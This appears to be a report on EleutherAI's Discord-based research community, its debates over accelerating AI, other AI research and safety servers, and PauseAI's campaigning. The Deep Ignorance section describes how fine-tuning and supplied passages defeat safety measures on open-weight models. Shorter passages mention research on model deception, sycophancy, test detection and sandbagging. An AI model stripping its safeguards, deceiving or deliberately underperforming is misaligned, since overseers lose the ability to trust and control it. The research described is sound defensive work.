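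The owner of a closed model can monitor and filter its inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it however they like. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a study that EleutherAI carried out with the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this point and cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. EleutherAI still favours open release, but it now treats the lack of safeguards as a serious problem, a concern that hardly appeared in its 2021 arguments.

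### The objection that EleutherAI sped things up

Critics mainly objected that replicating GPT-3 was capabilities research, work that makes AI more powerful, whatever the volunteers intended. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's future, reportedly turned EleutherAI down for this reason. Someone involved in the decision recalled telling Leahy that the group's work looked mostly like capabilities research, but that the fund would be interested in paying some of the same people to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, later made a similar distinction in practice. According to Stella Biderman, who now leads EleutherAI, it recommended $2.6 million over three years specifically for the institute's interpretability research.

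Around the time of GPT-NeoX-20B's release, Hobbhahn and Räuker described the broader worry of "accidental acceleration", in which safety-minded researchers learn something useful about building AI and it reaches people who care less about safety. They compared this to biologists making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. EleutherAI replied that its models were so far behind the best ones that they contributed very little to advanced AI, whereas useful alignment research might well depend on access to them. The critics accepted that the models helped safety research, but answered that researchers who don't care about alignment can benefit from open access too.

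Many more people work on AI generally than on AI safety. Hobbhahn and Räuker found 533 papers from 2021 that matched a set of AI safety keywords, against about 35,000 on AI and machine learning generally. They acknowledged that a keyword search is a crude measure. But if the people who downloaded EleutherAI's models were at all typical of the field, very few of them were doing safety research.

Leahy thought the charge of drawing attention to GPT-3 relied heavily on hindsight. He said that researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood its importance very quickly, and that alignment researchers had missed it. He has also said that releasing GPT-J may have been a mistake, though he does not believe it was, and that others can reasonably disagree with him.

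Leahy appears to be right about the leading laboratories, given how early DeepMind had its own model. The objection is stronger for organisations further behind. Rethink Priorities listed sponsored computing and open-source training tools as the next most important accelerants after publicity, and EleutherAI had published such a tool, the GPT-NeoX code. Rethink Priorities also advised developers not to release large new datasets, because data, code and small models can together help others build a large model. EleutherAI's training dataset, the Pile, would be an obvious example. Companies also used EleutherAI's models commercially. Anlatan, for example, used them in its first product, the writing service NovelAI.

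Some people in the alignment community thought the critics were wrong. Nora Belrose, who later led interpretability research at EleutherAI, said that too many people in that community believed open models and open publishing were bad for the world, and that she disagreed "pretty strongly". Michaël Trazzi tried to quantify EleutherAI's overall effect and found it "plausibly net positive", while noting that long-term impact is hard to measure. A stronger conclusion seems unjustified. The effect on the most advanced models was probably small, and the effect on everyone else is mostly unknown.

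### Keeping ideas back on an open server

Leahy said EleutherAI never had a policy of releasing everything. According to him, members made at least two discoveries about improving AI before anyone else and deliberately kept them quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which often improves a model's reasoning by getting it to write out intermediate steps before answering. The group published the idea later. Leahy did not identify the other discovery.

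This is difficult to verify. Leahy mentioned only one outside witness, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and was not completely sure that Yudkowsky was the person who had seen the draft. If the account is accurate, the members deserve credit for their restraint, but the critics also have some support, because people who said they were studying large models for the sake of safety had found a way to make them more capable. Chain-of-thought prompting became common anyway, so the group's silence can at most have delayed it.

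In July 2021 an idea spread much faster. On July 19 OpenAI released a set of image generators that could supposedly draw only the kinds of object in their training data, and its documentation gave this restriction as a reason for releasing them. Within six days a hobbyist in the EleutherAI community, known as RiversHaveWings, had combined them with CLIP, the OpenAI model that the server's #art channel was already using, so that they could draw what people described in words. EleutherAI recounts this proudly in its retrospective. The result was mostly striking art, but it also overturned OpenAI's safety assessment.

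Phang and colleagues acknowledged that the group relied on its members to judge what was safe to post in an open channel. This is hard to judge in casual chat, especially when the person with the idea may not yet know whether it works.

Leahy took the opposite approach at Conjecture, the alignment company he co-founded in 2022, which kept its research private unless it had decided to publish. He worried that someone trying to make a model safer or easier to interpret might stumble on a simple trick that made it several times more efficient. He also wanted employees to be able to argue for secrecy without harming their careers. He denied that he had changed his mind about EleutherAI, but conceded that a volunteer open-source community could not have Conjecture's level of security.

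EleutherAI's remaining leaders adopted a milder rule. They said they would take on only projects they believed would not increase the overall risk of an AI catastrophe, and would check this even for projects that looked like pure alignment research.

### How many people moved into alignment?

Leahy's best evidence of the server's influence was his report that five core members had changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, four of them to go into alignment. He credited the atmosphere, saying that machine learning researchers respected the group because it built real models, and that on its server they found people they admired taking alignment seriously. He also said he knew of several professors who came to the server for the large models and ended up thinking that alignment might matter.

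Other accounts make this believable. All three founders left to do alignment research full-time, Leahy and Sid Black at Conjecture and Gao at OpenAI. Conjecture had 18 full-time staff by the time of EleutherAI's second retrospective. In a farewell that EleutherAI published, one departing leader explained that the alignment problem was "still far from being solved". Shivanshu Purohit, the engineer who later helped run the institute, wrote that the server had led him to focus on AI safety for the first time.

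Still, four out of five is a very small count, and Leahy decided who was a core member and whose move was a direct result of EleutherAI. Even if the five had been a random sample of a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for the share going into alignment would run from about 28% to more than 99%. A slightly different definition would also change the result. Ben Wang, who built GPT-J, joined OpenAI to work on language models, and most of the members with experience in image generation went to Stability AI, which makes image generators.

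A larger problem is that nobody knows what these people would have done without EleutherAI. Gabriel Alfour, another co-founder of Conjecture, met Leahy through EleutherAI. But according to ivy.fm's *Podcasts about eleutherai*, a podcast directory, Alfour had become worried about AI after using GPT-3 and had decided to work on the problem before joining the server. EleutherAI gave him a collaborator, which may have been very valuable, but it did not persuade him to work on AI safety. The same may be true of some of the others. Changing jobs also does not in itself make AI systems safer.

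The departures also damaged alignment work on the server. EleutherAI reported that it had lost so many alignment researchers to Conjecture and OpenAI that it could do little alignment research beyond interpretability. The reading groups and discussions continued, but few people were left to act on what they discussed.

### Interpretability projects in the channels

Interpretability recovered first, helped a good deal by the open channels. In early 2022 Biderman, Igor Ostrovsky and a researcher known as nostalgebraist developed the "tuned lens", a tool for seeing how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. Then Ostrovsky started a company, the others were busy, and the project stalled. Belrose found the server because a friend told her about research in one of its channels. She took over the tuned lens and expanded it into several projects, including one on detecting behaviour that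 resembles deception. Soon nearly a dozen people were writing papers on related subjects, and the original channel became so crowded that EleutherAI gave them a new section of the server.

It is less clear who deserves credit for another well-known project. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a language model's hard-to-interpret internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. Biderman listed an influential early paper on the method, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, among EleutherAI's recent work. This surprised another researcher, who had understood that people at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, did most of the work and that EleutherAI only supplied computing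 power.

According to the reply, an author named Hoagy had opened a thread in the server's channel for community projects, and the work had moved there. Three of the paper's five authors chose to list EleutherAI as an affiliation, which the group allows any volunteer on its projects to do. Both descriptions could be accurate. The server seems to have provided a meeting place, computing power and some collaborators for research that people with other employers were also doing, so it is hard to say how much of the paper would have existed without EleutherAI. The same uncertainty affects any count of papers that list EleutherAI as an affiliation.

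### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

The best-documented safety study from EleutherAI is *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Developers usually make a model safer after training it, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can undo this with a little further training (fine-tuning). O'Brien and colleagues tried removing dangerous material from the training text instead, so the model would never learn it.

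The researchers tested the filter on biology. Real instructions for making weapons would have been too dangerous to work with, so they used WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. A language model listed telltale terms from 24,453 scientific papers, and a program searched for those terms in more than 400 million documents. Over 90% of the documents passed without further review. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training text. The milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

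The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). The models differed only in their training data, so the researchers could attribute differences in the answers to the filter. They also tested circuit breaking, an existing method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. The table shows how well each method kept the model from answering the biology questions.

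| What the tester does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the questions directly | Accuracy falls close to guessing | Broadly similar |
| Fine-tunes the model on ordinary encyclopedia text | No improvement in its answers | Protection quickly fails |
| Fine-tunes it on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant biology | Answers improve but stay worse than the unfiltered model's | Protection fails after a small amount |
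| Puts a passage containing the answer in the question | Almost as accurate as the unfiltered model | Resists much better |
| Fine-tunes it and supplies the passage | Protection fails | Protection fails |

Filtering did little harm to the models' general knowledge, although EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, mentions a slight decline on one test with the stricter filter. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as earlier methods. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the most they tried, is not very much, and that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good data. The WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

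When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing biology, the models learned some of it, but not enough to catch up with unfiltered ones. Stephen Casper, who led the testing of attacks, was less careful in the University of Oxford's announcement, where he said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The study used only one size of model, without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge better than general behaviour, since models trained on less toxic text were not consistently harder to misuse.

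This study counts only indirectly in favour of the Discord server. Biderman had the original idea, Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and training, and CoreWeave, which had supplied the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, donated the GPUs used to develop the filters. The models had the same design as one of the Pythia models. EleutherAI could do the work because it had spent years learning to train models in public, and it could describe its methods openly because it had no commercial secrets to protect. But the study looks much more like an ordinary research collaboration than a project volunteers started in a chat channel. Seven of the ten authors worked at the AI Security Institute, and the partnership between the two organisations had a coordinator.

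Other researchers have since extended the idea to models that learn from protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but recommends combining it with others, partly because researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

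Open-weight safeguards are now a main part of EleutherAI's safety research. The institute is looking for protections that survive fine-tuning and other attacks by people who have the weights. It also studies deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and models' ability to detect when they are being tested. With the safety research organisation FAR.AI, it runs an accelerator for research on making open-weight models safer during initial training.

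## Which other AI research and safety groups work on Discord?

Dozens of other groups do, but few combine amateurs, professional researchers and safety work as EleutherAI has. LAION, MedARC and other research groups brought volunteers and professionals together to make datasets and models, with alignment as a side interest at most. Other servers mainly teach people about AI safety or help them enter the field. Apart Research probably comes closest to EleutherAI's mixture, though its research competitions last only a weekend.

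### LAION and its second server

LAION is a non-profit organisation that assembles training data for AI models, mostly pictures, sound and video with matching text. It developed alongside EleutherAI, which lists it separately from the groups that EleutherAI researchers left to found. Christoph Schuhmann, who started LAION's first dataset, recalled in an interview that in spring 2021 he wrote some messy code for collecting captioned images and asked on Discord who wanted to help. A volunteer, who Schuhmann later learned was 15, wrote a program that split the work into small jobs, sent them to many free online notebooks and gathered the results.

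The first dataset, LAION-400M, had 400 million English image-text pairs, and a much larger one, LAION-5B, followed. The datasets contain captions and links to pictures on the web, not the pictures themselves. EleutherAI also credits LAION with supporting DALL-E Mini, a popular open image generator.

LAION was less open about its research than about its data. In their 2022 comparison, Phang and colleagues reported that LAION had a public Discord server but made heavy use of private threads. It also had a second, private server, where much of the research took place until it was ready to show. BigScience, which built BLOOM, kept its discussion in an invite-only Slack. An outsider in 2022 could therefore read nearly all of EleutherAI's discussion, some of LAION's and none of BigScience's.

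The comparison comes from EleutherAI's own members, who were arguing that theirs was the only major AI laboratory to work mainly in public. They did not estimate how much of LAION's research was done in private. They also considered the ML Collective, another open research group, a different sort of organisation because it mostly trained researchers and introduced them to one another.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported the most serious fault in LAION's work: more than 1,008 links in LAION-5B led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. The observatory did not need LAION's chat to find this because LAION had published the links. Open discussion might have exposed the problem sooner, but nobody could have inspected billions of links by hand. LAION later issued a cleaned version, according to Data Phoenix's *LAION introduced Re-LAION 5B, a relaunch of the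 popular dataset*.

LAION is still active. In 2026 it released LAION-BVD, a video collection. LAION extracted 1.3 billion video links from Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied much of EleutherAI's Pile. It downloaded about 80 million videos, totaling 13.5 million hours, then cut some into scenes and used AI models to write captions. LAION permits use of the collection only for non-commercial research. LAION's *News & releases* lists a later large audio dataset.

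The people and machines behind these releases have changed a lot since 2021. Schuhmann is one of 12 people credited with the video dataset, along with senior academics such as Bernhard Schölkopf. A LAION project received 4.56 million node-hours on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer for the year from March 2026, according to *LAIONsynthscale*, a notice from the European Union's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU. A node is one machine within a supercomputer, so this would be enough to run about 520 of them all year. Training EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B took roughly 22,000 machine-hours, though on a different kind of machine.

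### Four groups that grew out of EleutherAI

Louis Castricato's CarperAI worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI had used RLHF to make language models follow instructions. CarperAI wanted to do the same for models that anyone could download, and released trlX, which it described as the first public software able to apply RLHF to models with billions of parameters.

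CarperAI then announced a much bigger plan to train and publish a large instruction-following model with EleutherAI, Hugging Face and three other companies. It argued that the training would make models safer as well as more useful, since it reduced false and offensive output. This was a narrower idea of safety than the one in EleutherAI's alignment channels, and following instructions well also makes a model a more capable product.

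The large model appears never to have been released. CarperAI released StableVicuna in spring 2023, but as a set of changes to an existing 13-billion-parameter model. The online demonstration on Hugging Face is paused, and nearly all of CarperAI's models and datasets there date from 2022 or 2023. As of July 2026, Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*, an index of open-source projects, showed no code added to trlX since January 2024. CarperAI looks inactive, although its partners were better funded than those of most volunteer groups.

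MedARC has lasted longer. Tanishq Abraham left EleutherAI to start it as an open group for medical AI research. Stability AI's *Celebrating One Year of MedARC* describes its first-year projects, which included MindEye, which uses brain scans to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at, and radiology models developed with Stanford. MedARC is now the open research arm of Sophont, a medical AI company established in 2025.

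Under this arrangement, Sophont handles the funding, computing infrastructure and commercial partnerships. MedARC invites clinicians, students and hobbyists to follow its work as it happens and contribute code or ideas. Volunteers get free computing and can earn co-authorship of papers. These are sensible ways to keep volunteers, though MedARC gives no figures on how many stay. The collaboration is still publishing. Sophont lists several papers from May and June 2026, including Medmarks, a set of tests for language models on medical tasks.

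OpenBioML began as a spin-off Discord server. It built on the work of two programmers, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide, who had been replicating AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The server became a meeting place for open-source AI developers and biologists. Its best-known result was a study with researchers at Harvard and Columbia, who retrained a copy of AlphaFold2, called OpenFold, to see how it learned. EleutherAI also took part, but described its role as minor, mostly computing and help with interpretability. OpenBioML still describes itself as an aspiring open laboratory for machine learning and biology, but there is no clear sign that it was active in 2026.

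A programmer known as BlinkDL built a community around RWKV, a design for language models. Most current models are transformers, which look back over all the earlier text to produce each new fragment, so they need more computation per fragment as the text gets longer. RWKV is a recurrent network, which reads the text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Each step therefore takes the same amount of computation, but the model can lose details. EleutherAI says RWKV matches transformers at some language tasks and, unlike other recurrent networks, can be scaled efficiently to tens of billions of parameters. It is unclear how active the community was in 2026.

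### Nous Research, from volunteers to a company

Nous Research started later than these groups, in 2022, with volunteers who met on Discord, Twitter and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*. Its first task was easier because the volunteers could adjust models that companies had already released, such as Meta's Llama, which took much less computing than training models from scratch. Nous called the adjusted models Hermes. It also published YaRN, a way to adapt open models to longer texts with less computing.

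Nous later tried to work around the kind of chip shortage that had held EleutherAI back. It developed a way to train a model on processors around the world, so that people could contribute their unused computing power. Participants would earn cryptocurrency, which was also meant to discourage anyone from sending back corrupted results, although Schwartz noted that it might not fully prevent this.

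The method can work on home graphics cards, but Nous, a group that has become a company, planned to admit only people with access to data centres at first. In October 2025 a visitor to the Nous Research forum who was building a home computer asked what the odds were of contributing "in some meaningful way".

By April 2025 Nous had about 20 staff and had raised roughly $70 million, most of it from the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm. In October 2026 it raised another $90 million, at a reported valuation of $1.5 billion, to sell a business version of its AI agent, also called Hermes (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*). Nous says people have copied the agent's code more than 24 million times since February, though, as with EleutherAI's downloads, this is not a count of users.

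Nous presents its work as resistance to centralised AI, and it originally adjusted models to follow each user's views. People who fear catastrophe from advanced AI would see this as a different goal from safety, and some would consider it a worse one, because users can have dangerous aims.

### Servers for learning about AI safety

Newcomers can find most of the safety servers through AISafety.com. Its directory of communities, Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, also covers online groups, and more than 30 entries mention Discord. Some are student societies, such as those at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, that use Discord alongside local meetings. Others serve a single research group or YouTube channel, and a server called AI Ends Pub is for debates between people who worry about AI and people who don't. The field's biggest live chat community, however, is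 on Slack.

The directory gives each group an activity level. A version that Alignment Ecosystem Development last updated on 30 March 2026 lists most of the larger Discord servers as "active" or "very active". It gives no criteria for these labels, but it marks at least one Slack workspace as inactive and several other groups as semi-active, so the labels seem somewhat informative. The directory is less reliable about each group's purpose. It lists safety as EleutherAI's main focus, whereas EleutherAI presents safety as one of three areas, alongside open-source AI and the science of how models learn.

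One of the "very active" servers belongs to Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Its members discuss AI safety and help produce AISafety.info, which answers common questions about it. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the team invited readers to join the server to debate answers or volunteer as writers and editors. Volunteers also developed the site. Beginners can contribute without being able to train a model, and writing explanations is a good way for them to test their understanding.

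AISafety.info has been short of money. Its undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, described a "skeleton crew" spending about $6,000 a month, half the usual amount, and had raised $395 of the $40,000 it sought. The site was still publishing in February 2026, when the Alignment Research Feed picked up its new article on representation theorems in decision theory.

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons in which teams produce a small piece of safety research. According to its *Apart Sprints*, anyone can take part, on Discord or at a local site, and can join halfway through. Apart provides starter code and ideas, and its experts answer questions on the server. One winning project it lists degrades a model by varying amounts to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

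Apart Research told participants in one early 2026 hackathon to join the Discord server before the start, even though the event had a physical venue. Kamil's *AIxBio Hackathon*, which advertised an April 2026 event on AI and biology, put Apart's total at more than 55 events and 7,000 participants. A January 2026 hackathon on manipulation by AI drew over 500 people from 26 countries, who submitted 70 projects.

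A weekend is too short for most research, so the hackathons also serve to select people for longer work. The best participants can go on to a programme called Studio and then to a fellowship, where Apart helps them turn a project into a publishable paper. Apart reports that its alumni have published at leading venues and moved into AI safety jobs. This is a clearer path than EleutherAI offered its newcomers. It is hard to say how well it works without knowing how many of the 7,000 got that far, or would have found a safety job anyway.

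Apart also has tighter control over what its participants publish than is possible on a chat server. For a 2026 biosecurity event, the organisers planned to check submissions for dangerous information before releasing them and dropped proposed topics that would have directly tested biosafety defences.

Apart Research's hackathons cost less per person than the research that follows them. In a funding appeal, it estimated that $200 would pay for three hackathon participants, and $5,000 for one fellow to produce publishable research. Keeping people together between events is harder to fund. A Discord server keeps everyone's contact details in one place, but someone still has to start the next study group. The organiser of a Bogotá hub wrote in *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* that the missing piece was "someone whose job it is to keep the community working between events".

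Specialist servers include Mech Interp, which hosts interpretability projects with regular check-ins and reading groups, and Cyborgism, where members discuss how people could work with AI systems to speed up alignment research. Cyborgism is one of the few Discord servers in the directory that require an invitation.

### How the groups differ

The table gives each group's arrangements and its condition in 2026. LAION's admission policy is as Phang and colleagues described it in 2022.

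| Group | Purpose | Admission | Main output | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Open data for AI research | Public server, with a second private one | LAION-5B, LAION-BVD | Active |
| CarperAI | Training models with human feedback | Open recruitment through Discord | trlX, StableVicuna | Apparently inactive |
| MedARC | Medical AI | Open to volunteers | MindEye, Medmarks | Active, as part of Sophont |
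| OpenBioML | Machine learning for biology | Open collaboration | Work on OpenFold | Unclear |
| RWKV | One design for language models | Open project | RWKV models | Unclear |
| Nous Research | Open models and agents | Now a company, with a public forum | Hermes models and agent | Active |
| Rob Miles's server | Safety education | Open | AISafety.info | Active |
| Apart Research | Safety research and training | Open hackathons, selective fellowships | Hackathon projects, papers | Active |
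| Mech Interp | Interpretability | No invitation requirement listed | Shared projects, reading groups | Active |
| Cyborgism | Using AI to speed up alignment research | Invitation only | Discussion | Active |

LAION and MedARC have both brought amateurs and professional researchers together, but not to work on alignment. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that LAION had built a detector for sexual images and that BigScience had released its models under a licence meant to limit harmful uses. But they found little or no interest in either group in technical alignment or in the risk AI poses to humanity's survival. Members of Rob Miles's server discuss those risks at length, but they mainly produce explanations rather than research. Apart gets amateurs and researchers to do safety research together, but it does not build large models as EleutherAI did.

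### People who moved between them

Castricato is the best-documented example of someone moving between these groups. Castricato was at EleutherAI in 2022, led CarperAI's team, and ran language model work at Stability AI. By late 2023, Castricato was back at EleutherAI as a research scientist, still working on human feedback (Castricato, 2023).

EleutherAI and CarperAI were closely linked. CarperAI introduced itself as a laboratory within EleutherAI, though Connor Leahy later insisted in a comment on *Navigating the Open-Source AI Landscape* that it was a descendant but independent. Both groups recruited from the same small pool of people who knew how to train large models. Four of the ten people who wrote the 2023 paper on trlX, including Stella Biderman and Shivanshu Purohit, had also co-written the GPT-NeoX-20B paper.

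Abraham went from EleutherAI to MedARC and co-authored Sophont's 2026 papers. Leahy and Sid Black kept using Discord at Conjecture, which opened a server called Lemma where the public could test its tools. All three already had technical skills and contacts when they moved. There is much less evidence that beginners go from a teaching server such as Rob Miles's to a research group.

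## How do PauseAI and other campaign groups organise on Discord?

PauseAI uses its Discord server mainly to take in new volunteers and as a workspace for its teams. Its protests and contact with politicians happen elsewhere, and much of its decision-making has also happened elsewhere since early 2026. Other campaigns against AI development often use Discord less, or not at all. Nearly all the figures for PauseAI's size and results come from the group itself, and they measure quite different things.

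### From one server to a federation

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, starting with a Discord server. The group wants a global pause on developing the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, ultimately under a binding treaty. Meindertsma recruited the first members online and held weekly group calls. Some of them started groups in their own countries, often alone, by handing out flyers or contacting politicians. The groups that grew into national chapters set up their own weekly calls and Discord servers.

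Most of these people had never organised a campaign. PauseAI acknowledges that some new groups collapsed because one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away. Even so, PauseAI reported chapters in 13 countries in 2025, and by June 2026 it had more than 15 national groups.

PauseAI Global, the international body, runs the main website and social media accounts. National groups decide their own strategy and usually have their own website, accounts and legal entity, and their leaders meet regularly. According to PauseAI, most of the local groups below the national ones talk on the main Discord server, but some prefer WhatsApp or a separate server.

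The German chapter has a routine for starting local groups. First, someone offers to lead, either one of the chapter's volunteers or someone it reached by contacting nearby AI safety communities. A full-time volunteer then helps plan the first event, travels to the city, and helps hand out flyers and publicise the event online. The new group joins a monthly call with the others. If its leader moves away, the chapter tries to keep it going. A Discord server can help the chapter find leaders and keep groups going, but someone still has to travel to the city to help in person.

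PauseAI describes its structure as a federation and compares it to an octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms. Chapters run their own campaigns but must accept a shared mission, public positions and a code of conduct, which every member signs. They use the PauseAI name under a licence that the international body can revoke. The international body also wants control of the web domains and social media channels that chapters depend on, but had not finished arranging this by June 2026.

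Until December 2025, about twenty people set PauseAI's direction, and different members of this group attended each meeting. That month, PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* announced that Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had run the French chapter, had become chief executive. Meindertsma stayed on the board. Fournes now leads a small paid team, and senior volunteers and chapter leaders give their views through an advisory council.

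The new leaders also moved decision-making from what they called a "sprawling" Discord server to Notion, a program for shared documents and databases. Their rule is that if something is not written down, it does not exist. Discord messages are written down too, so their complaint was presumably that decisions made in chat are hard to find later, particularly for people who were not there. Volunteers still arrive and talk on Discord, but it is less important than it was when PauseAI was little more than a server.

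### What the teams do

Volunteers who want to work on something other than their local group can join one of PauseAI Global's teams. According to PauseAI, every team has a leader, a shared Google Drive folder, and a Discord role that gives access to a private channel. The leader keeps a document describing the team's responsibilities. Teams can otherwise work however they like. One welcomes newcomers, one hands out small grants for volunteers' projects, and one looks after the Discord server. Others handle publicity and maintain the group's software, including its Discord bot.

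Some teams have not lasted. A version of the list from October 2024 included an artists' team, which promised not to use AI art, and a team called Action Portfolio, which was meant to make it as easy as possible for new members to do something useful. PauseAI had already put Action Portfolio "on ice" by then.

The onboarding team most directly influences whether a newcomer becomes active. Its volunteers commit to two to five hours a week for at least three months, according to a PauseAI vacancy list. They host a welcome call every fortnight, message new members on Discord and follow up with some individually.

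Laiba Rehman, a very active volunteer whom Ginnia Cheng interviewed for Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* in October 2026, put an astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester on hold to work on AI risk. Rehman has handed out leaflets, run media campaigns and given public talks for PauseAI. Few members can give that much time. PauseAI UK, the British national group, has built its own web platform where volunteers with an hour or two to spare can find a task that suits their skills and location, claim it and record their progress. PauseAI is considering the platform for its other chapters. If they adopt it, yet another part of the work will move off Discord.

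### From a campaign plan to a legislator's inbox

PauseAI's first campaign across the federation targeted the India AI Impact Summit, a meeting of world leaders on 16–20 February 2026. The international team coordinated the campaign, and 12 chapters took part, each drawing up its own list of politicians to contact. PauseAI then asked supporters on its public website to sign a petition and email their policymakers.

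Supporters sent the emails with Activoice, a web tool that produces a personalised message to a representative in under a minute. They did not need to join the Discord server or know that it existed. PauseAI says the campaign produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries, as well as thousands of petition signatures. Activoice also let the group track how many people acted on its appeals, which it previously had no way to do.

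PauseAI thinks legislators mostly notice how many constituents care enough to write, so it does not expect these emails to persuade anyone by their arguments. It thinks its more experienced volunteers and professional policy groups can make the detailed case in person. Its main evidence is a conversation with Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, at a conference it held there that same month. She agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support.

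This is plausible, but one sympathetic politician is weak evidence, and the numbers are small. Even 5,000 emails would average about 360 per country, spread over many offices. There is no sign that the summit campaign changed any government's policy.

PauseAI's best-known legislative result came in 2025, when its volunteers and many other people contacted US senators about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A few hundred volunteers are unlikely to have decided a vote with such a large margin.

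PauseAI's German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and collected 152 professors' signatures on a statement calling for limits on dangerous AI. PauseAI also says its British chapter got about 60 policymakers to sign a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. These examples show that small groups of volunteers can get politicians' attention, which is a necessary first step, but politicians risk much less by signing a letter or attending a meeting than by casting a vote.

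### The London march of February 2026

PauseAI relies on Discord even less for the public side of its protests. An ordinary event page, PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, listed the time, place and demand for the march on 28 February 2026. The organisers wanted the head of every AI company to state support for a pause in principle. Each company would have to stop only if all the others did too, and independent auditors would check that everyone obeyed a treaty.

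The marchers met outside OpenAI's office near King's Cross and walked to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called the event the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Pull the Plug, a British group that objects to technology companies' control of AI, helped PauseAI organise the march, as did Mad Youth Organise and other grassroots groups.

These groups had different complaints. PauseAI fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, while many of its partners care more about jobs, surveillance or the environment. In a speech outside Google DeepMind, quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Fournes acknowledged these differences and argued that they made the groups' shared wish to slow down more persuasive. PauseAI says that at the citizens' assembly that closed the day, people who had come because of present-day harms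 ended up supporting a pause. That is the organisers' impression, and the audience was not neutral, since it had just marched behind placards demanding a pause.

The BBC and *MIT Technology Review* covered the march. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic, one of the companies PauseAI wanted to influence, said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. This is fairly close to what the marchers demanded, but nothing connects the statement to the march.

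### Members, volunteers and marchers

PauseAI had more than 1,500 people on its Discord server in October 2024. It still gave that number on its teams page long afterwards, so there is no reliable newer figure. In 2025, when the server had presumably grown, the group counted only "over 600 members". It did not define "members", but it evidently did not count most people on the server as members.

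Active volunteers are fewer still, and PauseAI has never published a total. By June 2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, though some may never have become active. About 80 people from 15 countries attended its training conference in Brussels in early 2026. The French chapter had more than 100 paying members, which is one of the more meaningful figures because people seldom keep paying for a group they have lost interest in.

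In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Stories about AI agents hacking companies appeared at about the same time. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. It is unclear what they signed up for. Leaving an email address would be enough to count, so the figure is better evidence of public alarm than of the number of new activists.

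Counts of marchers vary a lot too. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a participant's account of the February march, put attendance in the "thousands", roughly ten times PauseAI's own figure. Organisers have little reason to undercount, so PauseAI's number is more credible. On 21 November the group marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, described hundreds of protesters. In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, Mills (2026) reported about 1,000 and said that PauseAI considered the march its largest rally.

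| What someone counted | Figure | Date | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the Discord server | Over 1,500 | October 2024 | PauseAI |
| Members | Over 600 | 2025 | PauseAI |
| Applications to volunteer | About 200 a month | June 2026 | PauseAI |
| Marchers in London | More than 300 | 28 February 2026 | PauseAI |
| New sign-ups in Britain | Tens of thousands | September 2026 | Foot |
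| Marchers in London | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | 21 November 2026 | Anadolu Ajansı; Mills |

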